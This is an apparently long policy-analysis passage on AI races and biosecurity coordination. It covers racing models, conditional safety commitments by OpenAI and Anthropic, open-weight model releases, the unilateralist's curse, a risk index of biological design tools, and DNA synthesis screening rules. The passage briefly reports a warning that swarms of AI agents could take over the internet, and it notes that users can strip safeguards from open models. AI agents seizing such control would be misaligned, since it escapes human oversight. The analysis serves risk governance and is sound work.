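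Now suppose every team knows every capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team would have to cut its own safety below s − Δ. The second team will prefer to lose if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, or equivalently if s is no greater than Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/e, up to complete safety, without being overtaken, so it can be more careful when its lead is larger.

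In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take more risks to make up for their weakness. The model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 2:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

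In each row, the race is safest when nobody knows any team's capability, because teams that know they are behind, or that a rival is close, have a reason to take risks they would otherwise avoid. The order of the other two cases can change. If μ and e are both low, the race can be safer when everyone knows all the capabilities than when each team knows only its own. When each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, adding teams can reduce the danger, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win.

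Amodei described the same logic in an interview with ChinaTalk. He said that a country two years ahead might spend six months of its lead on making its AI safe, whereas evenly matched countries would have "no options". He therefore favours export controls, which can preserve a lead by slowing the rival.

The model depends on strong assumptions. It assumes one race with one winner, in which only the winner's precautions matter and every precaution slows a team down. All teams feel the same enmity, and no government can intervene. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, one participant replied that developers need some safety for an AI to work at all, and suggested adding a regulator. The first point holds for faults that would ruin a product, but a chatbot that helps with dangerous biology may work well for its other users. A regulator could make more difference, because it could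 penalise teams that cut precautions to go faster. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce the danger by building trust, merging or agreeing to move away from the equilibrium together.

The assumptions fit biological misuse only partly. An attacker can use any sufficiently capable model, so the losers' safeguards matter as well as the winner's. Developers also release new models several times a year, which gives them chances to respond to one another. Adding a filter to a finished model may hardly slow the developer, while months of laboratory testing could. The racing motive should therefore discourage testing and delayed release more than it discourages filters.

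The result about information concerns knowledge of rivals' capabilities. Knowledge of their safeguards could have the opposite effect, because in an assurance game it can give each party the confidence to adopt its own safeguards. A company that published its safeguards but kept its progress secret could, in principle, reassure rivals without encouraging them to race, although Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also make trust harder to build.

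### Promises that depend on rivals

Company safety frameworks rest largely on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls if-then commitments, under which the developer will add certain protections if a model reaches a certain capability. Some frameworks also include conditions about what competitors do.

In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised not to deploy a model with high capability in a dangerous area until it had sufficiently reduced the risk. It also reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces the clause, under which OpenAI would first have to confirm the rival's release rigorously, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.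 The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports a further condition that overall risk must not increase.

The clause limits what OpenAI loses by acting first, because the company need not keep a strict safeguard while a careless rival takes its customers. It can also be defended on safety grounds, since one company's refusal prevents less harm when attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere, though even partial controls stop some of them. The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival provides little protection if the rival has almost none, so much depends on the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI itself would have to judge. The clause may not last, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

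Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its earlier policy had included a commitment to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The new policy separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem" and argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

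Anthropic still promises to maintain its 2025 biological protections regardless of its rivals. Two other promises depend on competitors and apply to models capable enough to automate or greatly speed up AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. This is close to how a leader behaves in the racing model. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have adequate protection, it will match or exceed theirs, as a party in an assurance game should. Anthropic also promises that if a rival introduces a significantly better safeguard that it could copy at similar cost, it will make a serious effort to do so, though it might not delay a model in the meantime.

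These promises depend on which scenario applies, and Anthropic admits that it will often not know enough to tell. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think the company broke its earlier commitments, and that some have concluded no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Anthropic did adopt its biological protections before it had to, so that conclusion goes too far. But the policy change is good evidence that a voluntary promise becomes less reliable as it gets harder to keep.

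Mengesha sees openly conditional policies as a useful start, but objects that such clauses relax commitments instead of improving the response to danger. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and governments would file plans in advance for specified emergencies. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the party would do and what resources it had set aside. Parties could also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. The plans would give parties the confidence in one another that an assurance game requires, and a large enough bond would penalize defection in a prisoner's dilemma. For the bonds to work, someone would need the power to verify a failure and take the money.

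### Deregulating to win

Governments can reason the same way companies do. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz argued for beating China by out-innovating it, not by burdening developers with European-style rules. Abiri sees a similar pattern in China, which in 2023 dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules for generative AI but kept security assessments and strict content controls. He acknowledges that the evidence about China's motives is more circumstantial, because its government debates policy in private.

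According to Abiri, the case for deregulation depends on three assumptions: that a technological lead will last, that safety rules seriously slow innovation, and that racing ahead without them makes the country safer overall. He disputes all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so any lead may be brief. Well-designed rules can reduce uncertainty for companies and investors. Dismantling model testing and DNA screening makes it easier for small groups to obtain biological weapons.

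His evidence is strongest on how quickly capabilities spread, which limits what one country's rules can achieve. Much of the research he cites on the cost of rules concerns environmental regulation, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. An effect that is small in the car industry might still matter in AI if developers believe that a few months could decide the contest.

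The phrase "mutually assured" suggests a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country gains by deregulating but all lose when everyone does it. Yet Abiri also argues that deregulation does not achieve its own aims. If a country harms itself by deregulating whatever others do, there is no collective action problem to solve, and governments need only correct a mistaken belief. A country may harm itself in this way by dropping cheap biological safeguards, such as basic misuse filters, because they could protect it from attacks on its own soil. It is less likely to harm itself by declining to impose a long delay on its most capable models.

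### Calls to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging a worldwide slowdown in AI development, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* in The New York Times (Isaac, 2026). Amodei had a more immediate concern than biology: he warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet as soon as six months later, as *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* reports (Berkowitz, 2026). But a slower pace would also help with biological risk, because laboratory trials would be more likely to finish before newer models made them out of date.

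Agreement of this kind does not show which game the companies are playing. In both games, each company prefers mutual safeguards to none, so even one that intended to cheat would want everyone to promise to slow down. Sacrifices a company makes before its rivals commit are better evidence. Anthropic unilaterally committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it also delayed the first stage of training its next model until at least January 2027 because of safety and security concerns. These steps are more convincing than a statement, although a short delay may be only a small sacrifice for a leading company.

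Amodei wants democratic governments and industry to manage the pace of AI development together, while the United States seeks safety cooperation with China and keeps its export controls. He considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development, but as slowly as the United States could manage without losing.

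## Openly released models and the least cautious developer

A developer can correct the mistake of weakening a filter or ending a delay too early, but it cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to turn a request into an answer. Anyone can download them, run the model on a private computer, change it and remove its safeguards. The developer cannot monitor these users, close their accounts or make them install a safer version. Websites that host open-weight models can remove them, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual misuse, but people who already have copies can share them elsewhere.

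Licence terms are a poor substitute for the control developers lose when they release a model openly. Meta's licence for its open models prohibited military use, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes allegations that the Chinese military used them anyway.

Releasing model weights is the hardest case for shared restraint. Access controls are partly a weakest-link good, but a gap in one company's filters helps only the people who find it, and the company can close it. An open release permanently makes the capability available in every country at once. After that, other developers' precautions do little to limit anyone who can run the open model.

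### The unilateralist's curse

A developer can release a harmful model even if it is neither racing nor free-riding. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members can each take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on its own honest judgement of the common good, someone will take harmful steps too often, because the most optimistic member can act without the others' agreement. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

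In their model, N parties consider a step whose true value to the world is V. Each party's estimate is V plus a random error, and it acts if the estimate is positive. F(x) is the probability that the error is at most x. If V is negative, each party wrongly acts with probability p = 1 − F(−V), and at least one party acts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose 20 well-meaning developers could each release a model that would do more harm than good, and each has a 5% chance of judging it safe. All 20 hold back with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so at least one releases the model with probability 0.64. The result depends on both the number of developers and the quality of their judgement:

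| Developers able to release | Each has a 1% chance of error | Each has a 5% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |

These figures assume that developers err independently. If all 20 relied on the same flawed test, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and if their errors coincided completely, the 64% would fall to 5%. Developers share published research but run their own tests and set their own thresholds, so their errors are probably partly correlated. The assumption that developers mean well makes the figures too low, because a developer that expects to gain customers from a release has a reason to judge it safe.

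Penalties and assurances about rivals can solve the problems of racing and first-mover costs, but they do little to restrain a developer that sincerely expects its release to do good. Pooled judgement works better. If at least two of the 20 developers had to judge the model safe before anyone could release it, the probability of release would fall from 64% to 26%. If a majority had to agree, the probability would be less than one in a billion. But requiring unanimity would let the most pessimistic developer block a beneficial release.

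A developer can also correct for the unilateralist's curse without consulting anyone. If it is about to release a model that others have held back, their restraint is evidence that its own estimate of the value of release is too high. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, a party acting alone should proceed on any positive estimate, but each of four parties should proceed only if its estimate exceeds zero by at least one standard deviation of the error. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that people wrongly assume the curse affects rational agents as much as others. The correction is hard to apply to AI because a company may keep its weights private to protect its revenue, so its restraint is weak evidence that it thinks the model is dangerous.

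Another reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues take this objection seriously. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. They answer that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures. Releasing an open-weight model is also permanent, whereas a developer that wrongly withholds one can still release it a year later, having lost a year's benefits.

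National laws would only move the problem from companies to countries, because the government most in favour of a release would be the most likely to allow it. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights. After minimal evaluation, one company could publish the weights of a model that another considered too dangerous to open. The EU's code of practice recommends the same core precautions before release for open and closed models, but it is voluntary. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed open-source AI without addressing the particular risks of advanced models.

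### Who releases open models, and how far behind they are

Chinese companies make the most capable open-weight models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that it was probably the most capable open model then available. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are the other leading Chinese developers. In the United States, OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, its first since 2019, and Google DeepMind publishes its Gemma models under a licence that restricts their use. Mistral is the best-known French developer.

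Companies that publish model weights do not always continue to do so. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years but withheld those of Muse Spark, released in April 2026. Alibaba also keeps some of its strongest models closed.

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones depend on what the testers measure. *Open-weight models* collects estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The British government's AI Security Institute measured hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks (standard tests), some with public questions and some with private ones.

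| Source | What it measured | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall capability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
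| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The longer lag on private benchmarks may be more realistic, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. None of these estimates covers biology, and AISI warns against applying its results to other fields.

Still, open models have caught up in general capability with the closed models that first led companies to add biological safeguards. On Epoch AI's index, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) scores 143, and an open model Alibaba released two months later scores 146. GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, and Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) scores 152. These differences are within the index's margin of error, and models with equal overall scores may differ in biology. But the closed models' safeguards now protect against less than they did in 2025, because an attacker may be able to get similar help from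 an open model.

CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it used for comparison. Stronger refusals would restrict people who use the model through Z.ai's own service, but users who run their own copy can get round them. Capable models are also becoming easier to run privately. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware were a year or less behind the leading models.

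### An index of risky biological tools

The decision to release biological design tools rests with many more developers. The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*, published in 2025 by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, is the main attempt to rank these tools by risk. It found that 13 of 57 advanced tools had high potential for misuse. A RAND Europe presentation, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), explains how the index works.

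The analysts defined eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering and vaccine design. They found 1,131 tools, 890 of them in the scientific literature, 196 through experts and 45 through a targeted search. They shortlisted 367 that might have leading capabilities, then selected 57 to cover a range of tasks, designs and misuse-relevant abilities. They scored each of the 57 on those abilities and on its maturity and availability. Based on the combined score, they put the 13 high-risk tools (23%) in the "Red" group, for which they recommended action, and 15 (26%) in the "Amber" group, for case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

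The index's 13 Red tools are 23% of the 57 advanced tools selected for scoring, but only about 1% of all 1,131. Some of the 1,074 tools that the analysts did not score may also be dangerous. Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) are fully open source, but with so few tools, reclassifying one would change that share by almost eight percentage points. Availability also counts towards the score, so an open tool is more likely to be rated Red than an equally capable closed one. The 61.5% figure therefore shows only that many high-priority tools can no longer be withdrawn.

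The index is a guide to which tools to examine first, and a Red rating does not prove that a tool would help an attacker. Zakaria recommends urgent, more detailed testing of the priority tools, and adding cost-benefit analysis and threat modelling to future assessments. The index also rates each tool alone, but Lee, Worland and colleagues found that AI agents could carry out the first steps of using such tools (*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, 2026).

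New tools also appear faster than analysts can publish reports. Most of the 57 tools came out in the 18 months before the study. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a planned successor that would update its ratings continuously. The successor would publish summaries, share the details only with trusted governments, and give developers a calculator for assessing their own tools before release.

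### The case for openness

Open models have substantial benefits, and most people who download them mean no harm. Researchers can study how the models work and find faults that the developer missed, although openness does not guarantee that anyone will look. Some safety research, including part of AISI's work, requires access to the weights.

Openness also makes users less dependent on a few foreign companies. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which researchers in most countries can't afford. They can instead adapt an open model to a local language or a medical task, and a hospital can run one on its own computers and keep patient data there. No provider can later change the model or cut off access. Open models can also be much cheaper to run. In AISI's tests, a long cyber exercise cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and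 $1.19 with a DeepSeek model, though the DeepSeek model completed less of the exercise.

Evidence on the wider economic benefits of open-weight AI is mostly indirect. Özcan and colleagues cite a study's estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run, but few studies cover open-weight AI itself. They also report that the software platform GitHub hosted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, and that the number of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America rose sharply.

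Open models can help defenders too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than institutions such as hospitals. Defenders in biology would often take longer still, because after designing a drug with an open model they must test and manufacture it.

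Many of these benefits do not depend on the most dangerous capabilities. A clinic that translates medical notes does not need a model that can troubleshoot work with dangerous viruses. A vaccine laboratory in the same country might need one, but may find it harder than a famous university would to prove its legitimacy to a foreign company.

### Options between open and closed

Developers can share a model without publishing its weights by offering it through an app, letting other companies' software send it requests, or letting customers adapt a copy that stays on the developer's servers. In a staged release, a developer widens access step by step and can restrict it again at any point before publishing the weights. Özcan and colleagues want each step to depend on demonstrated safety. OpenAI partly followed this approach for its 2025 open models. It retrained versions for harmful uses and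 reported that even these did not reach its threshold for high capability.

A staged release delays general access to a capability only until another developer publishes an equivalent. In February 2019 OpenAI, citing fears of misuse, published only a small version of its text generator GPT-2. In August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own replica of the full model, before OpenAI released the original in November. Staging still helps a developer avoid a mistake of its own.

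Developers and governments often judge releases by marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technology already pose. This makes sense for a single decision, but it lets the least cautious developer set the baseline for everyone else. If each of ten successive releases increased the risk by 5%, none would look alarming, yet together they would increase it by 63%.

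Leaving hazardous data out of training gives more lasting protection, because users cannot unlock knowledge that a model never learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that this works better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and that it can make open models more resistant to tampering. However, filtering huge datasets is expensive and error-prone, and it removes knowledge that legitimate researchers want. Someone with the missing data could later train the model on it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that improvements in general AI may erode the protection that filtering gives biological tools.

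If one developer refuses to filter its data, an attacker can use that developer's model. Controlling the data at its source, as BlueDot suggests, would also restrain developers that refuse, because they could not get the data to train on. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra of RAND supports reserving the datasets most relevant to misuse for legitimate scientists. This would shift the decision about whether to restrict the data from AI developers to the laboratories and databases that hold it. These holders would also face the unilateralist's curse, since a single public copy would defeat the control. Data that is already public cannot be recalled, so the approach is most promising for data that scientists have not yet produced.

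Tiered access applies the same idea to the tools. Under NTI's managed-access framework, developers classify tools by risk, offer different levels of access and check that users are legitimate. Some companies already do something similar. Google DeepMind restricts its protein-design tool AlphaProteo to selected researchers. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in drug development, but the company does not make such capabilities generally available in its most capable model.

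Tiered access comes too late for the eight fully open tools in the Red group, although it could still cover improved versions. It also works only while nobody publishes an equivalent, and Zakaria notes that developers can build many such tools from open data. Controls based on computing power would miss these tools because they need so little of it. Tiered access is therefore most likely to last for tools that depend on private data or rare expertise.

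### What the lag buys, and for whom

While open models trail closed ones, defenders have some time to prepare. AISI describes the lag in cyber capability as a window in which people with access to the best closed models can act before others get similar capabilities without the safeguards. A software company can find and fix many flaws in a few months. In biology, if testers find that a new closed model gives dangerous help, governments and DNA suppliers can expect an open model to do the same before long, and can tighten their checks first.

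Few other biological defences are that quick. Four to ten months is too short to build a vaccine factory or improve the ventilation of a country's public buildings. A government that waits for a laboratory trial of each new closed model may also get the results after an open equivalent has appeared. The lag between closed and open models is most useful to governments that begin long-term preparations before they have conclusive evidence.

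The lag between closed and open models helps some countries more than others. Developers of closed models, and the governments and institutions to which they give early access, are the first to learn what open models will later be able to do. Rich countries can then do more to prepare because they have laboratories, manufacturers and money. Countries where a company such as Anthropic offers no service may get the benefits and the dangers at the same time, when an open model is released. The lag delays attackers who can wait, including state laboratories, by only a few months.

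Nobody has agreed to maintain open models' lag behind closed ones, and precautions that apply only to closed models could shorten it. If closed developers delayed each release by three months while open developers kept their pace, a six-month lag would shrink to three months. Defenders would keep their full head start only if they could use the closed model while the public waited. In August 2026, The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary framework reviewed certain closed models for cyber risk but did not yet cover open ones.

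## Screening DNA orders: careful suppliers against cheaper rivals

Governments can use the months before an open model catches up with a closed one to tighten checks on DNA orders. In DNA synthesis screening, a supplier checks the ordered sequences and the customer before shipping synthetic DNA or RNA. The supplier pays for each check, so a rival that skips it can sell the same molecule for less. Researchers have estimated the cost of screening per order, making this the clearest measured case of first-mover cost in biosecurity.

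### What a supplier checks, and what it pays

Many large suppliers follow a protocol from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry body founded in 2009. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, describe its main steps:

1. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of genetic sequences, including those of regulated pathogens.
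2. The supplier collects the customer's institution, address and contact details, and checks the customer's name against government lists.
3. If the software finds a worrying match, a human expert decides whether to accept the order, investigate the customer further or refuse. The supplier can also report a suspicious order to the authorities.
4. The supplier keeps its screening records for at least eight years, so that investigators can trace an order later.

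Determined buyers can sometimes evade these checks, so screening works best alongside other safeguards.

The most direct burden of screening is its cost. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (Cerles, Dingus-Simmons and Casagrande, 2026) cites an estimate of about $15 per order. That figure has stayed fairly constant while the price of synthetic DNA has fallen, so screening takes up a growing share of what a customer pays. For example, $15 would add 5% to a $300 order but 25% to a $60 order. The volumes are also large. One American supplier, Integrated DNA Technologies, has more than 130,000 customers and ships about 90,000 short custom pieces of DNA a day, nearly all for routine laboratory work.

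Screening also slows delivery and loses suppliers some customers. Beal and Alexanian (2025) point out in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* that some buyers prefer a supplier that delivers faster and asks fewer questions. They do not estimate how many buyers leave for this reason, so the $15 understates the full cost by an unknown amount.

Some orders are hard for even a careful supplier to judge. When an industry working group classified a set of test sequences, its members agreed on whether 76.4% were harmless or potentially dangerous, disagreed about 5.1%, and thought the rest too poorly studied to classify. A supplier that treats a doubtful sequence as dangerous may lose a legitimate customer, but it may be penalised if it ships the order and the government later decides it should not have. Beal and Alexanian argue that this gives suppliers a reason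 to oppose strict enforcement until somebody tells them which sequences they may safely sell. They help lead a consortium that is trying to do this by sorting sequences into those to flag, those to pass and those in dispute. A supplier could then show that it had handled the clear cases correctly, and regulators would not penalise it over the disputed ones.

*Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefit for every £1 spent on screening. This ratio depends on assumptions about how often attacks would otherwise happen, but screening would still be worthwhile for society unless the estimate were far too high. However, the supplier pays for the screening and receives very little of the benefit.

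Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, call this "a classic free-rider problem". The term fits the supplier that skips the checks, but the careful supplier faces a first-mover cost, which a common rule would remove. The rule would need enforcement because, as in the prisoner's dilemma, any one supplier could still save money by cheating.

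### From a voluntary protocol to a free tool

Companies began screening before any government asked them to. In 2002 researchers in New York showed they could make poliovirus without starting from a live sample, and a few DNA suppliers started to check their orders. In June 2006 a reporter for The Guardian, using an invented company name, had a short, deliberately harmless piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. That summer seven companies formed a consortium to harmonise their practices, hoping also to get sensible regulation in place before anything went wrong. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

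Three years later, competition nearly produced a weaker standard. A group of German suppliers had drafted a code under which human experts would examine doubtful orders. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, then announced a fully automated alternative that was faster and cheaper but less comprehensive. The journal *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics objected that many companies already did better, and the two manufacturers withdrew their plan within months. In November 2009 they joined three other suppliers in founding the IGSC, whose protocol required human review.

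This episode, which Epstein and colleagues recount, shows that reputation can outweigh a cost advantage. But it happened in an industry with a few prominent companies that knew one another and feared the same scandal. The American government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, which some suppliers thought was less strict than their existing practices. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, found that voluntary compliance was widespread. The market has since spread to hundreds of suppliers, many with no public reputation to protect.

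In 2024 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 20688-2, the first globally negotiated technical standard to set requirements for screening. No country has to adopt it, but it gives customers, suppliers and governments in different countries a common reference and lets a supplier satisfy several of them with one set of procedures.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), launched the same year, addresses the cost by offering free, open-source screening software that any supplier can use, as the World Economic Forum and NTI had called for in 2020. Experts from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America helped develop it, and IBBIS is based in Switzerland so that it does not appear to serve any one country's system. SecureDNA, another free service, compares orders in encrypted form, which protects customers' trade secrets.

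One good screening program can serve every supplier, which makes the software a best-shot good. Its adoption is closer to a weakest-link good, because a buyer refused by one supplier can try another that doesn't screen. Free software removes only part of the expense of screening, because a supplier still needs someone to investigate the matches and can lose customers who dislike waiting.

### How many suppliers screen

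IBBIS keeps a map of the world's DNA suppliers. According to Zakaria and colleagues, whose team includes staff of IBBIS and SecureDNA, only 69 of the more than 700 known suppliers (less than 10%) have "publicly identifiable screening mechanisms". This count leaves out suppliers that screen without publicising it, and could include some whose checks are poor. Cerles and colleagues cite a higher estimate, that about 15% of suppliers screen for dangerous sequences.

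Both figures count a small workshop and a multinational as one supplier each, so they don't measure the share of orders that suppliers screen. That share is probably much higher, since the major suppliers commonly screened by 2024 while smaller ones were inconsistent. But an attacker can look for the supplier with the weakest screening, so small suppliers matter more than their sales suggest.

Some suppliers fail to screen for reasons other than undercutting their rivals. In IBBIS's in-depth interviews in 15 African countries, researchers reported little or no screening by their suppliers. The main reason was that few African countries have clear rules about DNA synthesis. Such suppliers may lack guidance, money or trained staff, and free software and advice could help them, as petrol and vehicle repairs helped the smallpox campaign. This help would do little to change the behaviour of a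 supplier that could afford to screen but gained customers by not doing so.

Zakaria and colleagues worry that demanding rules could make matters worse, because suppliers in poorer countries may give up altogether if governments require the most advanced methods from the start. They prefer suppliers to begin with basic checks of sequences and identities and improve from there. Beal and Alexanian emphasise a different danger, that a buyer refused by one supplier will try another. They conclude that every supplier must eventually screen, and that the last ones will do so only when governments fine them or cancel their licences. The two positions are compatible if governments enforce a low minimum first and raise it later, but protection would be weaker until then.

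*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes more modest targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects. The targets are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, for 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests, and for enough secrecy that a malicious buyer cannot easily tell which suppliers are lax. This last target conflicts with public certification. A public list of careful suppliers brings them customers, which offsets the cost of screening, but it also reveals which suppliers are missing from it.

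### Why AI and biotech leaders asked for a law

Beal and Alexanian predicted that suppliers would come to want binding rules once enough of them had adopted a standard. They reasoned that a company that already pays for screening gains an advantage when the law makes its competitors pay as well.

Six months later, in June 2026, a group of suppliers did ask for such a law, in an open letter calling on Congress to make screening mandatory for sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA and for makers of the machines that produce them. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped to organise the letter, reproduces the text in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of the DNA suppliers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies.

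The signatories wanted screening partly because AI is improving quickly and they saw "a real possibility" that it would erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach. They called the present evidence mixed but said the case for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI, and they included Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher known for his scepticism about claims for AI. They described screening as one of the best understood and least disruptive safeguards available. They also wanted suppliers to keep records so that investigators could trace a threat that screening had missed, and because knowing that orders can be traced might deter misuse.

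AI companies have an obvious interest in this proposal, since supporting it costs them nothing and DNA suppliers would have to run the safeguard. The suppliers' signatures are better evidence of a first-mover problem, because many of the largest suppliers were already screening voluntarily at their own expense and were asking the government to make their rivals bear the same cost.

Large suppliers might also welcome a rule because it would burden small competitors. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) warn in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that established companies can comply more easily and so stand to gain. Hovde and colleagues argue that uniform standards would prevent this kind of regulatory capture. Free screening software strengthens their argument, because a new supplier would not have to build its own system. But small suppliers would still have to pay staff to review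 matches, and would spread that cost over fewer orders.

On 24 June, Senator Ossoff quoted the letter's warning about knowledge barriers in his own letter to the director of the White House science office, according to his office (2026).

### The American policy of November 2026

The White House had already tried to use federal funding to promote screening. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the American health department's preparedness office, explains that researchers with federal life-sciences funding would have had to buy from suppliers that screened. Suppliers only had to attest that they complied, and nobody tested whether they did. The requirement was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

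On 5 November 2026, 15 months late, the White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). It will take full effect in October 2027, after a 340-day phase-in. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its terms in detail.

Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, screen covered orders above a short minimum length with an approved system, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

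The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, will write the screening standards and test screening systems against them. It will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and run mock attacks on screening systems and suppliers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a company that trains researchers, says the health department will publish the list of approved suppliers in coordination with the agriculture department. Testing is the greatest change from 2024. When suppliers only have to attest that they screen orders, a careless supplier can make the same claim as a careful one and charge less.

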